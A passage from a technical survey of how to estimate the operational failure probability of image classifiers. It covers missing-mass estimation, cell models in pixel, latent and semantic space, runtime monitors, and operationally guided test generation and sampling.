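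Coverage that high is unlikely. Suppose the compressed digits follow a standard normal distribution in each of their eight coordinates, as the group's type of compression network is trained to approximate. The most probable cell, with a side of 0.1, then has a weight of $6.4 \times 10^{-12}$, so 170,000 cells hold at most about a millionth of the probability. Reaching 99% would take about $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ cells and 900,000 years. Real digits form clumps, which raises the coverage, but it would have to rise nearly a millionfold to reach 99%. The published figures are best read as failure rates for the evaluated cells alone.

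Dong and colleagues later sampled norm balls instead of ranking cells, and each ball surrounds a collected data point. Their confidence bound does not account for operational inputs that lie outside all of the balls, so an assessor needs to know how common such inputs are.

### Estimating the unseen probability

The missing mass of a sample is the total probability of everything absent from it. In the cell model, this is the probability that the next input falls in an empty cell. The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Operators picked part of the key, a three-letter sequence, from a book that fell open at some pages more often than others. Turing wanted to know how likely the current sequence was to have been used before. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

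The Good–Turing estimate is the number of cells that contain exactly one data point, divided by the number of data points:

$$G_0 = \frac{\text{cells seen exactly once}}{m}$$

This works because each data point can be treated as a new input, with the rest of the data as the sample. It falls in an unseen cell exactly when no other data point shares its cell. The share of data points that are alone in their cells therefore estimates the share of new inputs that will fall in unseen cells. If 300 of 10,000 images are alone in their cells, the estimated missing mass is 0.03.

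McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, show that the estimate is on average too high by at most $1/m$. They also prove an upper bound on the true missing mass $M_0$ that holds with confidence $1-\delta$ for any distribution over the cells:

$$M_0 \le G_0 + (2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{m}}$$

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added margin is 0.092, so an estimate of 0.03 becomes a bound of 0.122. Reducing the margin to 0.001 takes about 85 million images.

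The estimate is usually much closer than this bound suggests. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between $0.608/m$ and $0.617/m$, which gives a root-mean-square error of at most 0.008 for $m = 10{,}000$ images. That is still too coarse when the missing mass is below 0.001. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator is guaranteed to approach a ratio of 1 to the true value as the sample grows.

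An assessor who needs a tight bound can use fresh data. If 2,995 new inputs all fall in cells that already contain data, the missing mass is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, by the same formula as for operational tests without failures. The inputs don't need labels, because the assessor only checks which cell each one falls in.

Both methods assume that inputs are drawn independently from the operational profile, but video frames are not. If a robot films one corridor at 20 frames a second, nearly every frame has a close neighbour, and the estimate approaches zero even though the data cover only one corridor.

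### When every image is alone

If every image is alone in its cell, the Good–Turing estimate is 1, so the next image will almost certainly fall in an empty cell. The partition in the group's MNIST code comes close to this.

Norm balls can overlap, so they do not form cells, but the same idea works with distances. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) defines the missing mass as the probability that a new point lies further than $r$ from every point in the sample. The estimate becomes the share of sample points with no other sample point within $r$. With $n$ points, the estimate differs from the true value by at most $1/n + \sqrt{3/(n\delta)}$ with confidence $1-\delta$.

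The random-label experiment by Yang and colleagues makes it possible to apply this to CIFAR-10. Random labels would differ for about nine in ten of the closest pairs of images, yet the closest pair with different labels was 0.125 apart. Hardly any of the 50,000 training images can therefore have a neighbour within 0.100, the radius of Dong and colleagues' balls. The estimated missing mass is almost exactly 1, with an error of at most 0.035 at 95% confidence, so at least 96% of new photographs from the same source would lie outside every ball of that radius around a training image. For those photographs, the published estimate depends on the assumption that they are as easy to classify as images inside the balls.

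Maurer also shows that in high dimensions the missing mass can depend on a single data point. For example, suppose points are spread over a sphere of radius 1 in a high-dimensional space, with a rare point at the centre, and $r$ is 1.2. Points on the sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart, so each new one counts as unseen. But if the sample includes the centre, every point lies within 1.2 of it and the missing mass drops to zero. An estimate from one dataset may therefore be badly wrong for another of the same size.

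### What coarser cells cost

Larger cells contain more data points, so fewer inputs fall in empty cells. But larger cells are also more likely to contain inputs of two true classes. The next table assumes 10,000 data points on a unit square with a flat profile, and a straight vertical boundary between two classes that touch. Empty cells and cells that the boundary crosses both count as failing.

| Grid | Side of a cell | Expected share of demands in empty cells | Share in cells the boundary crosses | Approximate floor on the pmi |
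|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 × 250 | 0.004 | 0.852 | 0.004 | 0.856 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.010 | 0.368 | 0.010 | 0.378 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| 40 × 40 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.040 | less than 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The floor is lowest, at 0.027, with around 40 cells per side. That is higher than the Siemens classifier's test error of 0.018, so with this much data a fully cautious cell model would be less informative than ordinary testing. More data would lower the floor by allowing smaller cells at the same missing mass. An 80 × 80 grid with 40,000 points has the same share of demands in empty cells as a 40 × 40 grid with 10,000, but half the share in crossed cells.

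### Unseen, impossible and out of place

A cell can be empty for different reasons. A warehouse robot's photograph of a pallet from an unusual angle may fall in a cell that is empty only because the dataset is too small. A cell of random coloured speckle will stay empty because no working camera produces such an image. A cell of street traffic may be empty because the robot was not built for those conditions, although it would photograph real traffic if it left the warehouse.

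Dong and colleagues do not distinguish between cells that future data will fill and cells that no real input can reach. This matters because smoothing the profile gives weight to both. If 5% of the estimated weight lies on impossible images, counting those cells as failing adds 0.05 to the pmi for errors that can never happen. Assuming they never fail is also wrong, because their 5% should have gone to cells that the robot does use. Ranking the cells by weight does not solve this, since an impossible cell between two clusters of real images can rank highly and use up evaluation time.

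Missing-mass estimation does not require distinguishing impossible cells from possible cells that have not been seen. Impossible cells have no probability in operation, so they add nothing to the missing mass, however many there are. But the estimate only predicts how often new inputs from the same profile will be unfamiliar. It does not cover street scenes seen through the open door, because they come from a different profile.

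### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can have the system refuse to classify unfamiliar inputs instead of assuming a failure probability for them. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the current input while the system operates and raises an alarm if safety may be at risk. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) contrasts this with checking every possible input in advance.

If a monitor rejects every input outside the evaluated cells, each demand has one of three outcomes:

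| Outcome | Probability | With $C = 0.99$ and $\lambda_C = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | $C(1-\lambda_C)$ | 0.98901 |
| Accepted and misclassified | $C\lambda_C$ | 0.00099 |
| Rejected | $1-C$ | 0.01000 |

The worst-case bound of 0.011 splits into about 0.001 for misclassification and 0.010 for rejection. The system still can't handle 1% of demands, but rejecting them has different consequences from misclassifying them. At 20 demands an hour, a warehouse robot would stop for help about once every five hours. An aircraft on its final approach cannot stop, so its engineers need a safe response to a rejection and have to include the rejection rate in the fault tree.

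The simplest such monitor rejects any input farther than a set distance from all the collected data. Maurer points out that its false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs it rejects, is exactly the missing mass. With a distance of 0.100 in pixel space, a monitor built on the CIFAR-10 training images would reject at least 96% of ordinary photographs. Practical monitors therefore use learned features or the network's internal signals, so they no longer correspond exactly to the evaluated cells.

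*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they detect, using runway detection during landing as its example. Operational design domain monitors check whether the system is within its intended conditions, such as weather or location, and would flag the robot in the street. Out-of-distribution monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitors try to predict whether the specific model will get a given input wrong.

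Only the last of these directly targets misclassification. Dario and colleagues cite Guerin and others, who found that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. A monitor that rejects unusual pallet photographs may therefore stop the robot often without preventing many of its errors.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) studies object detectors that miss people, and argues that a detector's internal features can look normal while it is failing. Its monitor therefore also uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose network trained separately from the detector.

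Measured performance varies widely. SelfChecker's false alarms made it a poor source of labels for estimating a low pmi, but they do less harm when it is used as a monitor. On the MNIST network with the fewest false alarms, it caught 72% of errors and flagged 0.52% of correct answers. At those rates, a classifier with a pmi of 0.001 would see its probability of an accepted misclassification fall to 0.00028, and the system would reject 0.6% of demands. At SelfChecker's highest false-alarm rate, 45%, the system would reject nearly half of demands.

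To claim credit for a monitor, an assessor has to measure its detection rate on real errors, which are rare. With a pmi of 0.001, finding 100 misclassifications takes about 100,000 labelled demands. If the monitor catches 72 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is still about 62% to 80%. Retraining can make the measurement out of date. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that an alarm about changed data can trigger retraining of both the model and its monitor, and an update to the safety case.

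## Cells in pixel space, latent space and semantic space

Ordinary photographs often fall outside the evaluated cells because those cells are defined by pixel values, and a small camera movement changes thousands of pixels without changing the scene. An assessor could instead define cells in the latent space of a generative model, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Another option is to use semantic cells, which group images by a description of the scene ("pedestrian at dusk in rain") or by a named change to an image, such as a degree of blur.

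| | Pixel ball | Latent cell | Semantic cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Every image within a set distance of one image | Every image that compresses to nearly the same numbers | Every image with the same attributes, or images changed in a stated way |
| Is the true label fixed? | Usually, if the ball is small | Only if compression keeps the classes apart | For mild changes; attributes fix it only if the class is one of them |
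| Source of the weight | No workable estimate in pixel space | Density estimate on the compressed data | Counts from a usage log that records the attributes |
| What a proof can cover | The whole ball | The images that the model generates from the cell | Only changes that have a mathematical form |

### What a pixel ball leaves out

A pixel ball suits sensor noise, which changes each pixel a little, but not changes of pose. If a robot turns enough to move a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel, the pixels along that edge change by 1, far more than the Liverpool radius for MNIST or CIFAR-10. A sticker on a road sign covers few pixels but changes them a lot, so it also takes the image out of the ball. Thick fog does the same by turning black areas grey. A ball around a photograph taken in one of these conditions provides no evidence about the others, so the assessor needs a separate labelled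 photograph for each.

A pixel ball has the advantage of an exact definition, which a verifier can use directly, but the proof may still fail. Dong and colleagues tried a verifier called AI2 on one ball for each of four image networks, and it could not prove robustness in any of the four balls. For three of them, their sampling method estimated a failure probability below $10^{-18}$.

### The published latent-space procedure

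The Liverpool group compressed images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns each image into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an image.

In the 2021 version, Zhao and colleagues divided the latent space into cells. They took many points from each of the most probable cells, placed a pixel ball around the image for each point, and averaged the balls' failure probabilities.

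The journal version uses one ball per data point instead of latent cells. Dong and colleagues decode each compressed image into what they call a "clean" image, then add pixel noise to it to form the ball. The ball's weight comes from the latent point.

The 2021 cells had sides of 0.100 for MNIST and 0.125 for CIFAR-10, below the estimated class separations in latent space of 0.1003 for MNIST and 0.1947 for CIFAR-10. These separations are weak evidence that each cell has a single true label. If the encoded images followed a standard normal distribution in every coordinate and had random labels, the closest pair with different labels would be about 0.12 apart for MNIST and 0.48 apart for CIFAR-10. If the published separations are full distances, as on the Siemens square, both are smaller than these random-label distances.

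### Weighting one region and testing another

The weighted sum gives the pmi only if each weight and its failure probability refer to the same inputs, and in the latent-space procedure they do not. The weight describes how often operational images compress to a certain part of the latent space, and those images can differ in any detail that the encoder discards. The failure probability comes from tests on a single decoded image, or a sample of decoded images, with pixel noise added.

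Suppose 0.1% of operational photographs compress to one latent cell, and all of them show a ship. The waves differ between photographs and cause the classifier to misclassify 5% of these photographs, so the cell should add 0.00005 to the pmi. But if the decoder always draws the same smooth sea and the classifier handles speckle well, the measured contribution is 0.

There are also still as many pixel cells as before, as Zhao and colleagues concede. The encoder accepts any image, so every pixel cell still belongs somewhere in the latent space. In the group's code for MNIST, each latent cell corresponds on average to about $10^{220}$ pixel cells. Nearly all of them contain meaningless images, but the procedure doesn't identify the ones that matter. Testing a few balls per latent cell means assuming that they represent the rest.

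Reconstruction error weakens the claim further. Let $e$ be the largest difference between any pixel of a photograph and the same pixel of its decoded version, and let $\epsilon$ be the radius of the ball. The photograph lies inside its own ball only if

$$e \le \epsilon$$

The label also becomes less certain. If real images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, the ball around the decoded image is sure to exclude real images of other classes only if

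$$\epsilon < 2r - e$$

For CIFAR-10, $2r$ is 0.212 and $\epsilon$ is 0.100, so $e$ must stay below 0.112 for every pixel. For MNIST, the limit is 0.437. A decoder that shifts the edge of a pen stroke by one pixel can exceed either limit. In the robot study, Dong and colleagues report a reconstruction loss of 0.0030 on underwater test images. If that is a mean squared error, a typical pixel is off by 0.055, nearly the radius of 0.06 that they used, and many must be off by more.

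An assessor can check the first condition without labels by encoding and decoding new operational photographs and counting how many lie inside their own balls. If only 60% do, the other 40% are left out unless they fall inside another ball. Comparing the classifier's error rates on labelled photographs and their decoded versions would show whether the lost detail makes the task easier or harder.

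### Results for normal and adversarial training

Dong and colleagues applied the method to two networks per dataset. One was trained normally, and the other with adversarial training, which replaces the training images with versions altered to fool the network. They also ran DeepFool, a program that looks for the smallest change that makes a network make a mistake.

| Network | Test error | Estimated pmi | Balls evaluated | Average smallest change found by DeepFool |
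|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.0235 | 0.000474 | 70,000 | 0.198 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.000177 | 70,000 | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.0854 | 0.3152 | 25,000 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 | 25,000 | 0.337 |

Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi on both datasets, and DeepFool needed larger changes, which confirms that the training made the networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network makes nearly twice as many errors on test photographs as the other network, although its estimated pmi is less than a third as large. An engineer who chose it for its lower pmi would get the worse classifier if operational images resembled the test photographs. The pmi estimate would be the better guide only if operational images carried the kind of pixel noise found in the balls.

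Training images may explain part of the reversal. MNIST has 70,000 balls, which equals the number of images in the whole dataset, including 60,000 training images. If the CIFAR-10 balls also come from the whole dataset, five in six belong to training images, on which the adversarially trained network has an error of only 0.0013. That would help explain how its estimated pmi can be lower than its test error.

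The MNIST estimates are harder to accept. For the normally trained network, Dong and colleagues report that the equally weighted average over the balls is above the test error of 0.0235. The density weights therefore reduced the result by a factor of about 50 or more, which could happen if the method counts the profile twice. The estimate also depends heavily on the version of the procedure. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues obtained 0.0365, 77 times the later estimate, for an MNIST network with the same training and test errors, so a claim of 1 in 1,000 would fail under the 2021 version and pass under the later one.

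### Proofs over generated images

Instead of adding pixel noise to a decoded image, an assessor can connect the decoder to the classifier and verify the two as a single network whose inputs are latent points. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) did this for photographs of faces in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image, then joined the two latent points with a straight line. Decoding the points along the line gives pictures of a head turning from one side to the other. They wanted to prove that a second network, which detects 40 attributes such as baldness, gives the same answers at every point on the line.

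Verifiers that enclose the images in a convex set fail at this task because the set must also contain the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end pictures, a meaningless blend of two faces. ApproxLine, a program by Mirman and colleagues, follows the line itself. Each layer of the network bends the line into more pieces, and ApproxLine records the share of the original line that each piece represents. When there are too many pieces, it encloses groups of short ones in boxes and adds up their shares.

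In their small worked example, a box with a share of 0.6 lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, while a piece with a share of 0.4 crosses it. The probability of a correct answer is therefore at least 0.6. Finding where the second piece crosses the boundary would tighten this bound.

The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector 24,676. On 100 pairs of faces, ApproxLine bounded the average probability of a consistent answer to within 0.002 in under 30 seconds. For one turning head, it proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole line with each of four autoencoders. In another test, where the line added a moustache to a face, 30 attributes provably stayed the same, and the answer for "no beard" stayed the same with a probability between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

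These bounds are very tight, but they describe a line, which has no volume in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions. They also treat every point on the line as equally likely, so they don't account for how often heads face each way in operation. The bounds apply to pictures from the decoder, so Mirman and colleagues present the method as a way to check a classifier against a trusted generator, a generator against a trusted detector, or the consistency between the two.

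*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) makes the dependence on the generator explicit. Its method, GCERT, also verifies the decoder and classifier together along latent lines, and it makes independent changes follow perpendicular directions. A lemma shows that the result is sound if and only if the verifier is sound and the line includes the latent points of all the changed images. An assessor can test the second condition on real photographs, but cannot check it fully for a change such as rain, because no complete list of the changed images exists.

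### Learning natural variation from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator on pairs of images, each consisting of an original and a real altered version, such as the same room under different lighting. The generator $g$ takes an image $x$ and a latent vector $z$ and produces an altered image. The learned set of alterations is

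$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \lVert z \rVert \le \epsilon \,\}$$

This is a ball in latent space, but the generator turns it into changes of lighting instead of speckle.

They measure the quality of the set in two ways. The first is the distance from a real altered image to the closest image in the set. The second is the average distance from the real altered image to images the generator draws at random from the set, which indicates whether real alterations are likely under the model.

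| Alteration | Distance to the closest image in the set | Average distance to a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, shift and skew of MNIST digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Common corruptions of CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Lighting of indoor scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 |

Wong and Kolter prove that training this type of generator well makes both distances small, though they note that real autoencoders may not reach the theoretical limit. If the CIFAR-10 figure is a mean squared error, even the closest generated image differs from the real one by about 0.07 in a typical pixel. That is about 70% of the Liverpool radius of 0.100, so a proof over the learned set could fail to cover the real image either.

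For a reliability assessment, the random draws are more useful than the set because they could replace the assumption that inputs are uniform within a cell. Simple Monte Carlo sampling would work as before. The assessor would still have to make the training pairs match operating conditions, because a generator trained on equal numbers of foggy and noisy images will draw both about equally often, whatever the weather at the site.

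### Combined conditions

A classifier that handles fog and motion blur separately may still fail when they occur together. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, studies such combinations. Each alteration has a severity from 0 to 5, and each combination of severities acts as a semantic cell. A test applies one combination to a labelled dataset and records the classifier's accuracy. Three alterations give $6^3 = 216$ tests and four give 1,296.

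If alterations act independently, a classifier's accuracy under a combination of them should be predictable from its accuracy under each one alone. Arif and colleagues multiply the single accuracies, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three alterations give an expected accuracy of $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$ under all three. This product counts the classifier's ordinary errors several times. Their driving network is right on 82.2% of unaltered images. If two alterations had no effect, the product for the pair would be $0.822^2 = 0.676$, but the true accuracy would still be 0.822. Dividing the product for a pair by the accuracy on unaltered images removes the double count.

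Their program runs the tests with at most two active alterations and trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the rest without relying on independence. With three alterations, it runs 91 tests and predicts 125. They tried it on digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. They also stopped each test once its result had settled, which, together with the predictions, cut classifier runs by between 58% and 83%.

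Arif and colleagues report an error below 7% for their combined estimates. In the region where all three alterations had a severity of at least 3, which was not in the forest's training data, the error reached 0.109. Over 90% of the individual predictions were within 0.1 of the true accuracy, but that count includes the 91 tests used for training. If all the larger errors were among the other tests, up to 17% of the predictions for those tests could be off by more than 0.1.

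Errors of this size are acceptable for finding weak spots but not for estimating a small pmi. Suppose a robot works in clear air 90% of the time, in fog 8%, and in fog with motion blur 2%, and its classifier fails on 0.1%, 1% and 20% of inputs in those conditions. The pmi is 0.0057. If the predicted failure rate for fog with blur is off by 0.1, the estimated pmi is off by 0.002, more than a third of its true value. The scores that Arif and colleagues report for whole regions also give every combination equal weight. For this robot, an equal-weight average would be 0.070, about twelve times the pmi.

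The weights have to come from counts of each combination of conditions. If fog and blur each affect 10% of demands, anywhere from none to 10% of demands could have both, and a log that records the conditions separately cannot narrow this range. A log that records the conditions together for each demand can cover the common combinations with a few thousand demands.

Severe combinations of alterations can also make an image unrecognisable, so that it no longer has a true label. Arif and colleagues measure realism with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares a set of altered images with real ones and is higher when they differ more. For driving scenes, they judge images with a KID up to about 0.06 to be generally valid. But for CIFAR-10 they found recognisable and unrecognisable images with the same KID, so no single threshold can separate the cells that have a true label from those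 that don't.

No proof can cover a whole semantic cell. "Dusk, rain, pedestrian at 20 metres" describes an unlimited number of images, with different clothes, puddles and reflections, and no formula defines that set for a verifier. A proof can cover only part of the cell, such as one photograph under a stated brightness change or the images that one generator produces. Arif and colleagues likewise describe their scores as an empirical summary, not a certificate. To bound the failure probability in such a cell, the assessor has to draw real demands from it and have someone label them.

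## Generating tests where operation is likely

Debug testing can find many errors in a good classifier, but users may never encounter most of them. Since 2021, several groups have tried to direct testing towards inputs that are likely to occur in operation.

### Errors that users can meet

*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines an operational adversarial example as one with a relatively high chance of occurring in operation. It cites Adams's 1984 study of conventional software, in which about a third of the bugs in some systems would take 5,000 years of use to appear, so removing them barely changes the failure rate.

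This condition is stricter than realism. A photograph of a snow-covered pallet may look real, but a robot that never leaves a heated warehouse will not take it. Zhao and colleagues also leave out deliberate attacks, because an attacker's choices are hard to describe with a probability distribution. They do not set a threshold for "relatively high".

### Discarding implausible tests

A weaker requirement is that a test be plausible. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trained a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training data and used it to calculate each test's reconstruction probability, the probability of regenerating the image from its compressed form. They rejected any test whose probability fell below a threshold chosen to separate the training domain from a foreign dataset (clothing images for MNIST, CIFAR-10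 for SVHN).

On average, the filter rejected 42% of the tests from three existing generators, and every test from one of them, DeepConcolic. Dola and colleagues then added the reconstruction probability to the quantity that another generator, DeepXplore, maximises. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST, and 1.6 times as many for SVHN, as running DeepXplore unchanged and filtering its output.

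Which tests are rejected depends heavily on the generative model. For one MNIST classifier, the autoencoder rejected less than 1% of the tests generated by DLFuzz, while PixelCNN++, another generative model, rejected all of them. A threshold that separates digits from clothing may also be poor at separating plausible distorted digits from implausible ones. The filter doesn't account for how common the inputs that pass would be.

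Later work has mostly made the tests more realistic. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several image measures with active learning, in which a program chooses which images people should label. This combination outperforms filters that rely on one measure. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, compared two ways of restricting an image generator's latent space. Mixing the latent codes of images exposed more errors than random truncation and produced tests that were more valid and more diverse. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses a similar generator to change individual image features.

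*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) steers a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages, and adjusts the steering for each test. The method found 20–100% more relevant failures than existing methods in a similar running time, and people rated its images up to 90% more realistic. These ratings measure how real an image looks, not how often a particular camera would record it.

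### Searching near likely images

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, use the estimated profile to decide where to search. Their method, HDA, starts from seeds, existing images that it will alter. To choose them, it estimates each image's density in an autoencoder's latent space, multiplies this density by a vulnerability score and keeps the images with the highest products.

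Measuring each image's vulnerability directly would use up the testing budget, so HDA predicts it. One indicator is how steeply the classifier's scores change around the image. Another is how close the image's scores are to those of an image from a different class. Both correlated with measured robustness, with absolute coefficients between 0.56 and 0.79.

HDA then searches the norm ball around each seed with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, recombines and randomly alters candidates. Each candidate's prediction loss, $J$, is the negative of the margin used in adaptive multilevel splitting, so a positive value means the candidate is misclassified.

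The search maximises $J$ alone until most of the candidates are errors. It then maximises $J + \alpha L$, where $L$ rewards similarity to the seed and $\alpha$ is the weight on $L$. If most candidates stop being errors, the search returns to $J$. An ordinary genetic algorithm that used the combined score throughout ended up with no errors when $\alpha$ was large.

Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five datasets. They compared HDA with PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradients, and with coverage-guided testing, which alters images to activate more neurons. The last three columns give the share of 100 seeds around which each method found an error.

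| Dataset | Density of HDA's seeds relative to random seeds | PGD, random seeds | Coverage-guided, random seeds | HDA, own seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.6 times | 42% | 0.02% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6.8 times | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| SVHN | 4.1 times | 95% | 1.4% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 times | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.5 times | 99% | 8% | 100% |

Much of HDA's success comes from the seeds. When PGD started from the same MNIST seeds, it found nearby errors for 79% of them, more than HDA did. HDA's own search mainly makes the errors less visible. PGD was also faster, taking at most about 10 seconds per run compared with one to twelve minutes for HDA.

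The densities describe the seeds in latent space and depend on how well the autoencoder organises the images. On SVHN, clusters in latent space had almost no relation to the digits, scoring about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues also assume that operational inputs are distributed like the training data.

Errors near a likely seed can still be very unlikely. The robustness estimates for HDA's MNIST seeds correspond to a typical failure probability of about 1 in 4 billion within the ball, if the published logarithms are natural. The genetic algorithm still found errors around two thirds of those seeds. Users would almost never encounter such errors unless real variation causes failures much more often than the random noise used for these estimates.

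### What retraining on the errors did

To test whether the errors help repair the networks, Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 seeds from the estimated profile, generated errors around them and continued training the networks with those errors added to the training data. They then tested the retrained networks on a new set of errors around the same seeds, all of which the original networks misclassified by construction, and measured how many they classified correctly. The results below are for 50,000 generated tests.

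| Source of the tests | MNIST test error | MNIST new errors corrected | SVHN test error | SVHN new errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.3% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| PGD | 3.1% | 91% | 36.2% | 70% |
| Coverage-guided testing | 1.6% | 71% | 23.6% | 57% |
| Dola and colleagues | 2.9% | 51% | 27.8% | 18% |
| HDA | 1.8% | 99% | 19.4% | 91% |

HDA corrected the most new errors on both datasets, but after retraining, its SVHN networks made nearly four times as many mistakes on ordinary test images. If those images represent the rest of operation, the altered images must make up more than about 13.5% of demands for retraining to lower the pmi. For MNIST, the threshold is 0.5%. With only 500 generated tests, the SVHN test error rose to just 6.1% and the threshold fell to 1.9%, but the networks corrected only 51% of the new errors.

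Even 1.9% is probably far above the true share. Assuming again that the logarithms are natural, random noise around a typical HDA seed for SVHN causes an error about once in 3,900 draws. On these figures, retraining probably made the SVHN classifiers less reliable in ordinary use.

### From errors found to a failure rate

According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), researchers most often score test generators by how many errors they find within a testing budget. That count cannot serve as a failure rate, because the generators are designed to search where errors are common.

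Suppose an assessor has 10,000 unlabelled operational images. The classifier has high confidence on 9,000 of them and mislabels 9 of those. It has low confidence on the other 1,000 and mislabels 100, so the true error rate is 1.09%. The assessor draws 200 images with replacement, taking a low-confidence image with probability 0.9 each time. A typical result is 18 errors among 180 low-confidence images and none among 20 high-confidence ones, which gives a raw error rate of 9%.

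Because the assessor knows the selection probabilities, the estimate can be corrected. *DeepSample* gives the formula for draws with replacement:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $n$ is the number of draws, $z_i$ is 1 for an error and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting that image on a single draw. Each doubtful image has $\pi_i = 0.9/1{,}000 = 0.0009$, so the 18 errors give an estimate of 0.010. One error on a confident image would add 0.045 and raise the estimate to 0.055. Such errors occur in about 2% of samples, and the average estimate over all samples, including these, is the true value of 0.0109.

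The correction requires every image to have a known, nonzero probability of being selected. It cannot be applied to a genetic algorithm, which does not draw from operational images and produces each altered digit with a probability that nobody can calculate. Adaptive multilevel splitting also moves towards errors, but it tracks the probability at each level.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, apply a correction of this kind in DeepEST, which chooses operational images for people to label. After a random first draw, it favours suspicious images with probability 0.8 and otherwise draws at random. Signs of suspicion include low confidence and unusual network activity. DeepEST never selects the same image twice, so the probabilities change at every step. If it selects image $i$ at step $k$ with probability $q_{k,i}$, the estimate from that step is

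$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j \in s_k} y_j + \frac{y_i}{q_{k,i}}\right)$$

where $s_k$ is the set of images already selected and $y$ is 1 for an error. The sum counts the known errors, and the fraction estimates how many remain. With 12 known errors among 10,000 images, an error selected with probability 0.002 gives $(12 + 500)/10{,}000 = 0.0512$. A correct answer gives 0.0012. DeepEST averages these estimates over all steps. The random draws ensure that it can select any remaining image, and they limit the influence of an unexpected error to five times what it would be under purely random selection.

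Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five networks, using benchmark test sets in place of operational data. One MNIST network made 95 errors on 10,000 images. In 200 tests, the confidence-based version of DeepEST found 45 of these errors on average, while random sampling found 2. Without correction, finding 45 errors in 200 tests would give an estimated error rate of 22% instead of 0.95%.

Finding more errors did not always improve the accuracy estimate. The mean squared error of the confidence-based version was about 1.2 times that of random sampling on that network, and seven times that of random sampling on one CIFAR-10 network. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data found fewer errors but estimated accuracy better than random sampling on three of the five networks.

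### Retraining and reassessment

Zhao and colleagues proposed a loop in which engineers would estimate the operational profile, choose seeds from it, search for natural errors around them, retrain the classifier and reassess its reliability. If the result fell short of the target, they would use it to choose seeds and guide the search in the next round.

The reassessment needs fresh data, because retraining fits the network to the old tests. Suppose retraining corrects the 45 errors that DeepEST found in the MNIST network and changes none of its other outputs. The network would pass all 200 old tests, although 50 errors would remain among the 10,000 images. Accuracy on new images from the camera might not improve at all. The SVHN results show that retraining can also cause errors on inputs the network used to classify correctly. An assessor who uses the cell model can keep the cell weights,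 since retraining does not change the operational profile, but has to measure every cell's failure probability again.

Littlewood and Wright's objection to repeating a test until the system passes also applies to the loop, even with fresh data in every round. Suppose the pmi stays at 0.001 despite retraining, and each round ends with 2,995 new operational tests. The classifier has a 5% chance of passing them all in any one round, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. To keep the overall risk below 5%, the assessor could allow 0.5% per round, which requires 5,296 error-free tests.

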